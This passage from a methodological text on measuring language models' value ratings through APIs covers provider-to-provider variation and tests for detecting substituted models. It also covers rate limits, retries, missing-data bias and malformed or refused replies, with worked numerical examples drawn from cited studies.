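The studies so far compare average performance. A mixture of providers could also increase the variation between runs. Grayzel (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. Three open models graded the same 200 proofs in four runs through OpenRouter, which chose the provider for each call. Grayzel measured how often each model's pass or fail verdict matched a human expert's.

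Of the three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. Ten providers served it, and none handled more than a quarter of its calls. Gemma-4-31B varied least, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and a single provider handled about 93% of its calls. GPT-OSS-120B had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

Grayzel calls this suggestive but not conclusive. He used only three judges, and they are different models, so DeepSeek might vary more than Gemma even on a single server. He recorded the provider of every call but did not run a comparison with the provider fixed. Four runs are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. Even if two judges were equally variable, more than a fifth of such comparisons would show a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek and Gemma.

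DeepSeek's agreement with the human grades was 86.0% and 86.1% in the first two runs and 89.8% and 90.5% in the last two. A change in the mix of providers, a model update or chance could have caused the increase. The provider's effect is also unclear for the models in Kauk's survey that were served by more than one provider, because five answers per combination of model and reasoning setting are too few to separate it from ordinary variation between runs.

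### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two endpoints give replies from the same distribution. The test needs only the text of the replies, so it works with any API. The researcher sends the same prompts to both endpoints and samples replies from each. One endpoint serves as the reference, which can be a copy of the model on the researcher's own server, the developer's API, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

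She then calculates a distance between the samples, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar replies are within each sample with how similar they are across samples:

MMD = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts by counting the positions at which they have the same character. For ratings, a simpler measure is enough, which is 1 if the two ratings are equal and 0 if they aren't. With a fixed set of possible answers, the distance between two sets of ratings is then the sum of the squared differences between the answers' frequencies. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this form to compare how models choose between software tools.

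Suppose endpoint A rates the hen statement 20 times and gives two 4s, twelve 5s and six 6s, while endpoint B gives six 4s, eleven 5s and three 6s. The frequencies differ by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.15², or 0.065.

The last step is a permutation test, which shows whether chance could produce such a distance. The researcher pools the 40 ratings, divides them at random into two groups of 20, and recalculates the distance. She repeats the random division thousands of times. If the endpoints are identical, the original division is equivalent to a random one. In this example, about 38% of all possible divisions give a distance of at least 0.065, so the data provide no evidence that the endpoints differ.

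But the average rating fell from 5.20 to 4.85, and the distance doesn't reflect the direction of the change. If she uses the difference between the averages in the same permutation test, only 15% of divisions give a difference as large. That is weak evidence from one statement, but if the average ratings of all 20 statements fell by 0.35 points, the overall difference would be more than seven standard errors. Comparing averages is therefore better for detecting a provider that shifts all ratings the same way. The distance is more useful when a provider changes only the spread of the ratings, for example by sending some calls to another model.

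In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with altered versions, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt. Their test detected the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at detecting a subtle change, storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It always distinguished between two entirely different models, except that it sometimes failed for pairs within the Llama family.

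They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but says that he did the work in his Stanford role and that no provider saw the results before publication.

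An endpoint can fail the test without being much worse. On a programming benchmark, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but distance explained only 39% of the variation. The relationship could be even weaker for value ratings, because the test compares passages of dozens or hundreds of tokens, while a rating may depend on just one. Passing doesn't guarantee that ratings will match either, unless the researcher runs the test on her own items.

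Later methods try to detect providers that send only some calls to a cheaper model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank test by Zhu and colleagues, which draws one reply per prompt from the endpoint and about 100 from a local copy of the model. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any rank among the local ones when they are ordered by the probability the model assigns them. The test needs a local copy, so it can't check closed models.

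*KBF* (2026) checks for substituted models by asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, and it can compare closed models. In four tests with substitutes of similar strength, a provider had to reroute 34% to 75% of calls before one round of questions would detect the substitution 95% of the time. With two rounds, the range was 22% to 55%. Smaller shares can still ruin a measurement, as the hen example shows with 10% of calls rerouted.

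Estimating which models a provider has mixed in is even harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves that if two substitute models have the same pattern of answers, this kind of audit can find only their combined share.

*API-TAIL* allows for differences between honest providers. It measures how improbable each reply is under a local copy of the model, corrects for one overall temperature, and counts the replies that are still very improbable. The researchers set the threshold high enough to accept a range of legitimate configurations. With that tolerance and 200 requests, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected a provider that replaced 10% of short replies. *API-TAIL* detected 33% of such cases when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and nearly all when it came from another developer. When the replies were longer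 and the substitute was the previous release as served by its developer, it detected none. The researchers work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies and compared their own method with rivals they had adapted themselves, so independent tests could well find a smaller gap.

The test accepts an endpoint as honest even if it uses a different temperature, a presence penalty or a default system prompt. This tolerance is sensible for catching fraud but unhelpful for measuring values, because each of these differences can change a rating. A researcher who wants to combine ratings from two providers should therefore compare the ratings themselves.

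### The developer's own API and chatbot

Using the developer's own API avoids third-party providers, but the developer's servers can also have faults. In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic described three errors that had degraded Claude's replies in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third affected how the servers selected the most probable tokens, which could change a one-digit rating directly. A researcher who measured Claude's values during those weeks would have seen no sign of most of these errors in her data.

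People often assume that a model's API results also apply to the chatbot version. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested this assumption for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to each chatbot and to the closest matching API model, five times each and within seconds of each other.

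On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbots. Two runs also agreed more often on whether an item was right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chatbots. The ranking of the seven systems changed considerably, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 between API and chatbot.

Two of the benchmarks are more closely related to values than the rest. One measures sycophancy with pairs of posts in which people describe a conflict. The second post reverses who was in the wrong, so a model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the chatbot, the largest gap in the study. On the other benchmark, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse in the chatbot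 (90.8% against 93.9%). In both tests, the model judges a situation rather than giving a number on a scale, but the results make it doubtful that value ratings collected through an API describe the chatbot.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' system prompts lowered the agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' level. The average absolute accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature or top_p had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the reasoning budget had a small effect in only one test. However, the circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that a chatbot and its matching API used exactly the same version of a model.

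The nearest evidence on ratings comes from psycholinguistics. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate metaphors such as "Sarcasm is a knife" for familiarity, comprehensibility and how easily they evoke an image. They collected the ratings twice through the API and twice in ChatGPT. Correlations between the two API runs were 0.98 to 0.99, while those between the two ChatGPT runs were 0.66 to 0.91.

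This comparison exaggerates the effect of using the chatbot. Through the API, Mangiaterra and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and calculated an expected rating from token probabilities. ChatGPT allows neither, so its ratings included the full effect of chance. The ChatGPT ratings matched human ratings slightly better than the API ratings did for the comprehensibility of English metaphors (a correlation of 0.78 against 0.74), but much worse for the familiarity of Italian ones (0.20 against 0.42).

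### An experiment that would measure the effect on value ratings

The 100-call example could be extended to test providers directly. The researcher would choose an open model that at least ten providers offer and send each of the 20 statements ten times to each provider. With ten providers, that is 2,000 calls, or about 20 dollars at Kauk's prices. She would specify the provider and all settings for every call, and interleave the calls so that every provider handles them at the same times of day. Running a copy of the model on her own server, with the developer's weights and recommended settings, would show which providers' results differ from the original model's.

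She should also send a second set of 200 calls to one of the providers and analyse it as if it came from an eleventh provider. Any difference between that provider's two sets would show how much results vary when the provider stays the same, a control that Wu and colleagues lacked.

As in the comparison of two models, ten runs would give her about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two given providers. She could also estimate the provider variance much more precisely with ten providers than with three. If the estimate were 0.1, its 95% interval would be about 0.05 to 0.33 with ten providers and 0.03 to 4 with three.

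To find out why the providers differ, a researcher could repeat the calls without specifying the settings. If the providers then differ much more, their defaults are responsible for the increase. If they differ as much as before, the cause is more likely to be the weights, the template, a hidden prompt or the software. Repeating the calls after two weeks would show whether the same providers still stand out.

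Besides the overall average, the researcher should calculate the animal score minus the property score separately for each provider. If one provider raises only the animal ratings, she could report a difference in the model's values that comes entirely from the server. With ten runs, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.1, so she would need about 20 runs per provider to have more than an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point disagreement between two providers.

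## What do rate limits and failed calls do to the result?

Some of the 2,000 calls in that experiment would probably fail. A failed call returns no model reply, so there is no rating to record. Failures tend to affect certain items, models or replies more than others, which can bias the score. If they were unrelated to what the researcher was measuring, she would lose only some precision.

### How limits and retries work

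A rate limit is a provider's cap on how much a customer may send in a given time. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens, and a customer who reaches either limit must wait. The limits apply to a whole organisation or project, and some models share a limit, so a colleague's work can cause the researcher's calls to fail. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of models.

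If a call exceeds a rate limit, the provider refuses it with status 429. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, a limit of 60 requests per minute may also apply second by second, so a program that sends all 20 statements at once can fail even though it stays far below 60 per minute. OpenAI also refuses calls when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Status 503 means the model itself is overloaded, regardless of how much the customer has sent.

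A high output limit can also lead to rejected calls. OpenAI counts each call against its token limit as the maximum output requested or the estimated length of the prompt, whichever is larger. Suppose the limit is 150,000 tokens per minute. If a researcher allows 8,000 output tokens per call, she can make only 18 calls per minute, even if every reply is a single digit. If she allows 100 output tokens and her prompt is 150 tokens long, she can make 1,000. Reasoning models need the larger allowance, so they reach token limits sooner than models that answer immediately.

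After a temporary refusal, the program should wait before trying again. The refusal may include a minimum waiting time. If it doesn't, OpenAI recommends delays that grow with each attempt, plus a small random amount. The program might wait about one second after the first refusal, then two, four and eight. The randomness keeps parallel calls from all retrying at the same moment. Refused calls count towards the limit, so retrying immediately can prolong the problem. OpenAI's software library also retries automatically. If it makes three attempts for each of the researcher's program's six, a single rating can take 18 requests.

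Waiting does not resolve some API errors. OpenAI also returns a 429 error when an account has run out of credit or reached its spending limit, while Anthropic returns a 400 error when an account reaches a spending limit the customer set. A program that retries each call a few times and then moves on would skip every remaining item.

### Which calls fail

Suppose the researcher's credit runs out after 80 of her 100 calls. If her program completes each run before starting the next, she loses the fifth run but still has four ratings for every statement. If it collects all five ratings of one statement before moving to the next, with the animal statements first, she has no ratings for the last four property statements. Completing each run in turn and shuffling the statements within it spreads such losses over all the statements and requires no extra calls.

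Failed calls should be more common at busy hours and on popular endpoints, because the servers have less spare capacity. If a researcher measures one model on a busy afternoon and another at night, the first will probably have more missing ratings.

Long replies are at particular risk of failing because many programs stop waiting after a fixed time, the timeout. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, had this problem when they tested models as coding agents, which write and run software over many steps. One model, GLM-5.3 flash, took up to half an hour on a single step, but the program controlling it stopped waiting after about six minutes without data. Its first runs ended without any code. After Liu and colleagues fixed this problem and a second fault in their set-up, the model passed seven of 13 tasks.

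A timeout can bias the average rating if long replies tend to give different ratings from short ones. Suppose a model reasons briefly about the hen statement in 80% of calls, with an average rating of 5.5, and at length in the other 20%, with an average of 4.0. The average over all calls is 5.2, but if the timeout cuts off every long reply, the average of the remaining ratings is 5.5.

Retries make this error harder to see. Each retry samples a new response, and the program resends the prompt until the model happens to reason briefly. The cell then has five ratings, with none missing, and the same average of 5.5. The researcher can notice the problem only if her program also logs the failed attempts.

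Retrying after a 429 or 503 error is much safer. These errors normally occur before the model has generated anything, so they can't depend on the rating it would have given. They can still depend on the item, the time of day or the length of the prompt, but the researcher can record all of those.

### What an aggregator does with a refused call

A researcher who uses an aggregator such as OpenRouter may never see a failed call. When a provider returns a rate-limit error (429) or a server error, OpenRouter by default sends the call to another provider of the same model. It also tries providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds last. Among the stable providers, the chance of being tried first is inversely proportional to the square of the provider's price.

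Suppose provider A offers a model for one dollar per million tokens and provider C offers it for three dollars. C gets one ninth of A's weight, so in quiet periods A handles 90% of the calls and C handles 10%. If A gets busy and refuses half of the calls it receives, those calls go to C, so A handles 45% and C handles 55%. C's share is even larger if OpenRouter also moves A to the back of the queue.

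If C's servers raise every rating by 0.3 points, the average is 0.03 points above A's level in the quiet period and 0.165 points above it in the busy one. The model appears to have changed by about 0.14 points, although every call in the researcher's data succeeded. If A gets busy just as the program reaches the property statements, the shift affects only the property score and no longer cancels out when she subtracts one score from the other.

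OpenRouter lets customers list the providers they accept, in order, and turn off automatic fallback. If the list has only one provider and that provider refuses a call, the researcher sees the failure. OpenRouter warns that a shorter list leaves fewer alternatives when a call fails, which matters for a company with users waiting. For measuring values, a missing rating is usually better than one from an unplanned endpoint, because the researcher can collect it later from the provider she chose.

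Some software can switch to a different model when a call fails. OpenRouter does this only if the customer has listed substitutes. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a similar option in the LiteLLM software library, which sends the call to another group of models after a set number of retries. In a value measurement, a switch would record one model's rating under another model's name. OpenRouter returns the name of the model that answered, so the researcher can check for this.

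### What the gaps depend on

How much harm missing ratings do depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Ratings are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the item, the model or the rating. In August 2025, a database fault took OpenRouter down for about 50 minutes. If a researcher had randomized the order of all her calls, the ones that fell in the outage would have been a random sample of them. The mean of the remaining ratings would still be unbiased, but less precise.

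Ratings are "missing at random" if the gaps depend on facts the researcher has recorded but not on the missing ratings themselves. For example, her program may send the property statements last and reach the token limit while sending them. Property ratings are then missing more often than animal ratings, but among calls for the same statement, the missing ratings are no more likely to be high or low than the ones she received. She can correct for the imbalance by averaging the ratings for each statement before combining the averages.

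Ratings are missing not at random if, even among calls that look the same in the researcher's records, the chance of losing a rating depends on what that rating would have been. The timeout that cuts off long reasoning is an example, because the lost replies would have contained lower ratings. The remaining ratings are the same whether the lost ones were 4s or 6s, so no calculation on them alone can reveal the error.

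Researchers who use APIs can deal with missing replies more easily than those who survey people, because they can ask again under better conditions. If they suspect that the timeout caused the failures, they can raise it to an hour, repeat all calls for a few statements and compare the new averages with the old ones. They can also check whether longer reasoning goes with lower ratings among the replies that did arrive. If it does, the missing replies would probably have had lower ratings too.

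### The 100-call example with 25 missing ratings

Suppose the ten animal statements have an average rating of 6 and the ten property statements an average of 4, so the true overall mean is 5.0. All 50 animal calls succeed, but half of the 50 property calls fail at random. The researcher now has 75 ratings and can combine them in several ways.

| Method | Overall mean | Animal score minus property score |
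|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 5.00 | 2.0 |
| Average all surviving calls | 5.33 | 2.0 |
| Score every failure as 1 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| Score every failure as 7 | 5.75 | 0.5 |
| Average within items first | 5.00 | 2.0 |

Averaging the surviving calls directly gives (50 × 6 + 25 × 4) / 75, or 5.33, because animal statements now supply two thirds of the ratings. Averaging each statement's ratings first gives every statement equal weight, however many of its calls succeeded, so the expected overall mean is 5.0. The mean from a particular set of 75 ratings will still differ from 5.0 by chance, but with the run variance of 0.5 from earlier and the statements treated as fixed, the lost calls raise the standard error only from 0.07 to about 0.09. Averaging the calls directly shifts the mean by 0.33, more than three times that standard error.

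Filling in missing ratings also distorts the run-to-run variance. Scoring failures as 1 raises the variance within a typical property cell from 0.5 to 2.5, so the model seems far less consistent than it is. Replacing each missing rating with its cell's average lowers the variance. If the two remaining ratings are 3 and 5, for example, adding three 4s reduces the variance from 2 to 0.5. The average stays at 4, so the score doesn't change, but a reliability calculated from the filled cells would be too high.

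The rows with failures scored as 1 and as 7 are still useful, because together they give bounds. Whatever the missing ratings would have been, the mean of the complete data must lie between 4.25 and 5.75. The distance between the bounds is

share of ratings missing × (highest rating − lowest rating)

which is 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 points. With 5% missing, it would be 0.3 points.

Bounds need no assumption about why calls failed, so they also cover ratings that are missing not at random, but they are wide. They are most useful for checking whether a conclusion could depend on the missing ratings. In this example, the animal score is at least 0.5 points above the property score even if every missing property rating was a 7, so the missing ratings can't reverse the model's preference for animals. The size of that preference could still be anything from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Bounds don't include the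 ordinary variation between runs, which adds further uncertainty.

If each property call has an even chance of failing, a given statement has a 1 in 32 chance of losing all five calls, and the chance of losing at least one of the ten property statements this way is about 27%. If one is lost, a plain average of the remaining 19 item means would be 5.05, because property has one fewer statement. The researcher can correct this by averaging within each subject before combining the two, but only if she assumes that the missing statement would have scored like the other nine.

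Only new calls can supply the missing statement's rating. If the statement was the one about the rich owner's lost wallet, the ratings of the other nine are little help in predicting how the model would have rated it. The missing rating could be anywhere from 1 to 7, which adds 0.3 points to the range for the overall mean. By the time she makes new calls, the provider may have changed something. To check, she can resend a few of the other statements at the same time and compare their new ratings with the old ones.

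### When a failure counts as a wrong answer

On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, researchers can score a failed call as wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, did so deliberately in *Why benchmarking is hard*. It varied only the provider to measure how much a model's score depends on it. It tested gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning, GLM-4.6, one version of Qwen3 and two of Kimi K2.

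Epoch tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It averaged four runs for each model and provider instead of the usual 8 to 32, because more would have cost too much. It retried each failed call up to three times and scored the question as wrong if every retry failed. Every model's scores differed between providers, more for some models than for others. Epoch traced errors to several causes.

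| Problem | Where Epoch found it |
|---|---|
| Refusals because of rate limits | Mainly Fireworks, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra and SiliconFlow, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the output limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks, among others |
| A lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras |
| No reply within ten minutes | A few replies |
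| Endless repetition up to the output limit | Rare |
| Reasoning setting lost between OpenRouter and the provider | Amazon Bedrock, for gpt-oss-120b |

Providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A value study that compares a new model with an older one could therefore lose more of the new model's ratings. The last problem in the table can occur even when every call succeeds. Amazon's endpoint performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

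On this test gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 output tokens, so Epoch dropped providers that didn't allow enough, such as Novita. It still scored providers that cut off only some long replies, and those cutoffs lowered their scores.

The scoring rule combines how often the endpoint replies with how good its replies are. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly whenever it replies. The same model would score 80% on an endpoint with no failed calls, but 68% on one where 15% of calls still fail after the retries. Small gaps between providers could also be due to chance. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it saw variation of that size even with identical set-ups. OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, but Epoch kept editorial control.

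For the scores on its benchmarking website, Epoch instead makes sure that no errors remain before it reports them, except in pathological cases. Both rules make sense for their purposes. A customer choosing a provider gets nothing from a failed call, so counting it as wrong describes the service fairly. The published scores are meant to describe the model, and a call the provider rejected is no evidence of what the model knows.

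A rating scale has no wrong answer, so a failed call has no natural score. If the researcher records it as a 1, which means strong disagreement, an overloaded server would make the model look strongly opposed to property. For a reverse-worded statement, the same 1 would count as the strongest possible support. Recording the midpoint is also misleading, because a 4 means that the model is neutral. Similarly, when a judge rates texts from −10 to +10, a program that stores 0 for a failed call records that the text neither supports nor opposes the value.

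The proportion of failed calls is still useful, but it should be reported separately from the score. Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of their 215 coding-agent runs from the results because those runs ended in gateway or quota errors, and they reported that number separately.

### When a low loss rate is misleading

The political questionnaire study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues also left failures out of the scores. Of the 3,720 planned calls, eight still returned rate-limit errors after repeated retries. The researchers did not fill in the missing answers, and they compared two languages using only statements for which the model had given a valid answer in both.

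All eight failed calls were to Mistral Large, the model that caused the four Spanish ranking reversals on the economic axis. They made up 1.1% of its 744 calls, compared with a failure rate of 0.2% for the whole study. With four runs per cell, eight failures could leave at most two cells without any answers. Even if all eight were in the same language, the lowest and highest possible averages for that language would differ by only 0.1 points on the scale from 0 to 3.

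The effect on the political scores could be larger, because five of the 18 statements on the economic axis produced 57% of the movement between English and Spanish, counted regardless of direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that missing answers can't create a difference between languages by themselves, because each comparison uses matched statements. This holds if the model answers every statement the same way in both languages. But if its answers shift left on one statement and equally far right on another, the total shift is zero, and losing one of the two creates a difference. Mistral's 1.7-point shift is present in the statements it answered, and the missing answers could at most have offset some of it.

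A loss rate as low as 0.2% can cause little error wherever the failures occur, but at a few percent it matters much more which calls fail. Suppose the researcher gives her 20 statements to ten models, which takes 1,000 calls, and 25 calls fail, a 2.5% loss rate that few readers would worry about. If all 25 were property calls to one model, that model is in the same situation as the worked example, and its surviving calls average 5.33 when they should average 5.0. With fixed items and five runs, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.1, so this model would appear to differ significantly from an identical one.

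Missing texts can be concentrated in a few models. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) measured how repetitive and formulaic models' prose is by having 18 models complete 112 writing tasks ten times each. Only 1.15% of the 20,160 expected texts were missing, but all of those came from three models.

| Model | Missing texts | Share of the model's 1,120 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 140 | 12.5% |
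| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77 | 6.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 1.3% |
| The other 15 models | 0 | 0% |

All 77 of Luna's missing texts were workplace chat messages, so it lost 29% of its texts in that category.

Within each model, the losses were also concentrated in particular tasks. The published counts imply that 21 of the 2,016 combinations of model and task had no texts and five had some missing. About nine in ten missing texts therefore came from tasks that had lost all ten attempts. If each of Muse Spark's calls had failed independently with a probability of 12.5%, the chance of losing all ten attempts at a given task would have been about one in a billion. Something must have affected whole tasks, but Roongta and colleagues don't give the cause. They plan to record failed calls in future.

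They rescored the models using only the tasks that all 18 had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, and seven models moved in between, each within its range of uncertainty. The losses therefore did little damage here, partly because the middle of the ranking was already so uncertain. These scores measured style rather than values, but API failures don't depend on how the text is used afterwards. The pattern of failures is a reason to doubt that the five calls in a cell fail independently, which the 1-in-32 chance above depends on. If failures come in blocks, statements with no ratings at all are much more common.

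Comparing models only on statements that all of them completed is a good default, but it can discard much of the data. If ten models have each lost a different statement, only ten of the 20 remain. Comparing the models two at a time keeps 18 statements for each pair, but the set of statements then differs slightly between pairs, so model A could score above B, B above C, and C above A. Filling the ten gaps with new calls is usually better than either approach.

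Sometimes researchers can adjust the standard of comparison instead. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) tested whether 39 models chose consistently among sets of answers to five moral questions. Each model faced 160 such choices. Seror sent each request up to three times and left the round empty if there was still no usable answer, so some models had fewer choices than others. A model with fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict itself and would look more consistent for that reason alone. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 sets of random choices from the same rounds that it had answered, which gives the random choices the same advantage. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of their random sets. However, a model would still look too consistent if it tended to give no usable answer in the rounds where it would have contradicted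 itself.

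## What happens to replies that contain no usable rating?

A call can succeed and still give the researcher no rating because the model's reply is malformed, meaning it doesn't contain exactly one number on the scale. Here are seven kinds of malformed reply, each with an invented example responding to the hen statement.

| Case | Sample reply | What it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Number outside the scale | "9" | An answer, perhaps on a 1–10 scale |
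| Two numbers | "5 for a short time, 7 for life" | An answer to a narrower question |
| Range | "4–6" | An answer that doesn't settle on one number |
| Text around valid JSON | "Here is my rating: {"rating": 5}" | A valid rating that a strict program rejects |
| Empty reply | (nothing) | A fault of the pipeline |
| Reply cut off at the output limit | "The main question is whether hens suffer when" | A fault of the pipeline |
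| Refusal | "As an AI, I have no personal opinion on farming." | An answer in its own right |

Researchers should fix pipeline faults, because the model would have given a rating if the set-up had worked. An empty reply from a reasoning model has often been truncated. Most APIs report why the model stopped, so researchers can check whether this happened.

A refusal is different because there may be no rating to recover. If a model declines to rate the caging of hens in four calls out of five, those refusals are evidence of how it handles the subject, and reporting only the rating from the fifth call would hide them. The researcher should therefore count refusals as a separate result. Ranges and double answers also carry information, but she can convert them into ratings (for example, "4–6" becomes 5) if she sets the rule before seeing the data.

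### How the reading rule changes the data

Kauk told the models to respond only with a JSON object, which is text with named fields, such as "rating", that programs can read easily. Of his 3,330 calls, 3,220 (96.7%) gave a valid answer. The other 110 were 70 technical failures, 36 replies without usable JSON and four with missing or invalid values. Of the valid answers, 419 had other text around the object. Kauk's program accepted these, but a strict program would have kept only 2,801 answers, or 84.1% of the calls.

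Discarding the 419 replies could have affected the results more than their number suggests. If some models add text every time, a strict program would have removed as many as 83 of the 666 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Kauk found that risk estimates were higher from more expensive models. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. If cheap models add text more often, the strict program would have discarded mostly low estimates and raised the average.

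A lenient program makes other mistakes. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) asked for ratings from 1 to 7 or 0 to 10. In one version of the test, the models gave their reasons first, so the replies contained many other numbers. The researchers' program first deleted repetitions of the scale, such as "1 to 7", "out of 7" and "where 1 = …". It accepted "1" but not "one". When it found no number, a researcher read the reply and entered any rating by hand.

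A poor rule for handling unusable replies can also produce a false finding. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, measured how unusual models' one-word answers were in different formats. Granite used the CSV format correctly only about 1% of the time, and its malformed replies, taken at face value, made it look far more original than it had been in plain chat. Parikh therefore compared only models that followed a format at least 90% of the time. He also discarded replies that copied the placeholder from the prompt, because a program could record the placeholder as an answer.

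### Selection by retry

Many programs respond to malformed output by sending the prompt again, which can bias the average just as retries after a timeout can. Suppose a model rates a statement 6 after brief reasoning in half of its calls and 2 after long reasoning in the other half. The true mean is 4. The output limit cuts off 80% of the long replies, so 50% of calls return a 6, 10% return a 2 and 40% return nothing usable. If the program retries until it gets a valid answer, the mean is

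(0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5.33

Dropping the truncated replies without a retry would give the same 5.33, but 40% of the ratings would be visibly missing, compared with 6.4% after up to three attempts. The run variance also falls from 4 to 2.2, which makes the model look more consistent than it is.

Retries also make the bounds that the previous section used as a safeguard unreliable. If she fills in the 40% of ratings missing after first attempts with 1s and then with 7s, the mean must lie between 3.6 and 6.0, which includes the true value. Doing the same with the 6.4% still missing after three attempts gives 5.06 to 5.44, which excludes it. Bounds therefore have to use the first attempts.

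Raising the output limit fixes the problem only if she repeats every call for the statement. If she keeps the valid 60% and repeats only the truncated calls with no output limit, the mean is 4.8 (0.6 × 5.33 + 0.4 × 4) rather than 4. The repeated calls sample from all the model's possible replies, so half of them return a 6, although every truncated reply would have ended in a 2.

Setting a generous token limit from the start avoids replies that are cut off before they give a rating. Kauk allowed up to 32,768 tokens for a reply with an explanation of at most 150 words. Pate and colleagues first tried 1,000 tokens, found that reasoning models often failed to answer, and doubled the limit for those models.

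### Which models and questions lose ratings

Malformed output varies greatly between models. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three endpoints 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0 and sorted the failures by type. They counted an output as malformed if it was missing, truncated, degenerate or impossible to parse.

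| Endpoint | Malformed outputs in 1,500 calls | Share of task failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Groq) | 130 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Groq) | 20 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | under 1% |

Value ratings would probably produce fewer malformed replies than this capability benchmark, because a digit is easier to format than a function call. The gap between models is more relevant, since a researcher who compares a small model with a large one may lose 9% of the small model's ratings and 1% of the large one's. However, three endpoints are too few to show that size causes the gap, and Gemini also differed in provider and reasoning settings.

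Retrying would hardly have helped in this test. On the smallest model, only one of the 150 tasks switched between success and failure across the ten runs, so nearly all the malformed outputs came from tasks that failed every time. In a value measurement at temperature 0, the same pattern would leave some cells with no usable ratings.

Pate and colleagues studied ratings directly by repeating four political psychology experiments with ten models in place of the human participants. The models read about a policy, such as oil drilling or the DREAM Act (a proposed US immigration law), and rated their support for it. The conditions differed in the arguments, party positions and instructions that came with the policy.

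In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, more than 10% of the ratings were missing in at least one condition. In 17 of these 18, the share of missing ratings differed across conditions by more than chance would explain. In the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act, six models had missing ratings concentrated in the control conditions, which gave no arguments or party positions. In another experiment, Claude 3 Haiku had missing ratings only when the prompt included a cue to think about party loyalty, while most of the missing ratings for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 occurred without that cue.

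Ratings missing more often in one condition than another are a serious problem for an experiment, because its result is the difference between conditions. If a model answers the control question only when it has a favourable view, the control average will be too high and an argument for the policy will seem to have less effect than it really had. Pate and colleagues left the 18 combinations out of their main comparisons. That avoids false differences, but the remaining results describe only models that answer political questions readily.

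They interpret the gaps as models opting out, and some replies did state that an AI has no opinion on the issue. Truncation could also explain some of the gaps, because 11 of the 18 combinations used reasoning models, which had only 2,000 tokens for both reasoning and reply. Counting refusals and truncated replies separately could show how much each contributed.

Asking for reasons before the rating reduced the number of missing ratings. Among the five models that don't reason by default, the number of combinations with too many missing ratings fell from seven of 20 to three. But GPT-4o mini now failed to answer 18 of 47 times in the control condition on the DREAM Act. Such an instruction can also change ratings that were never missing. In the same experiment, the rank correlation between GPT-4o mini's support for a policy and its view of the arguments rose from 0.53 to 0.79.

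### Constrained output

There are four common remedies for malformed output.

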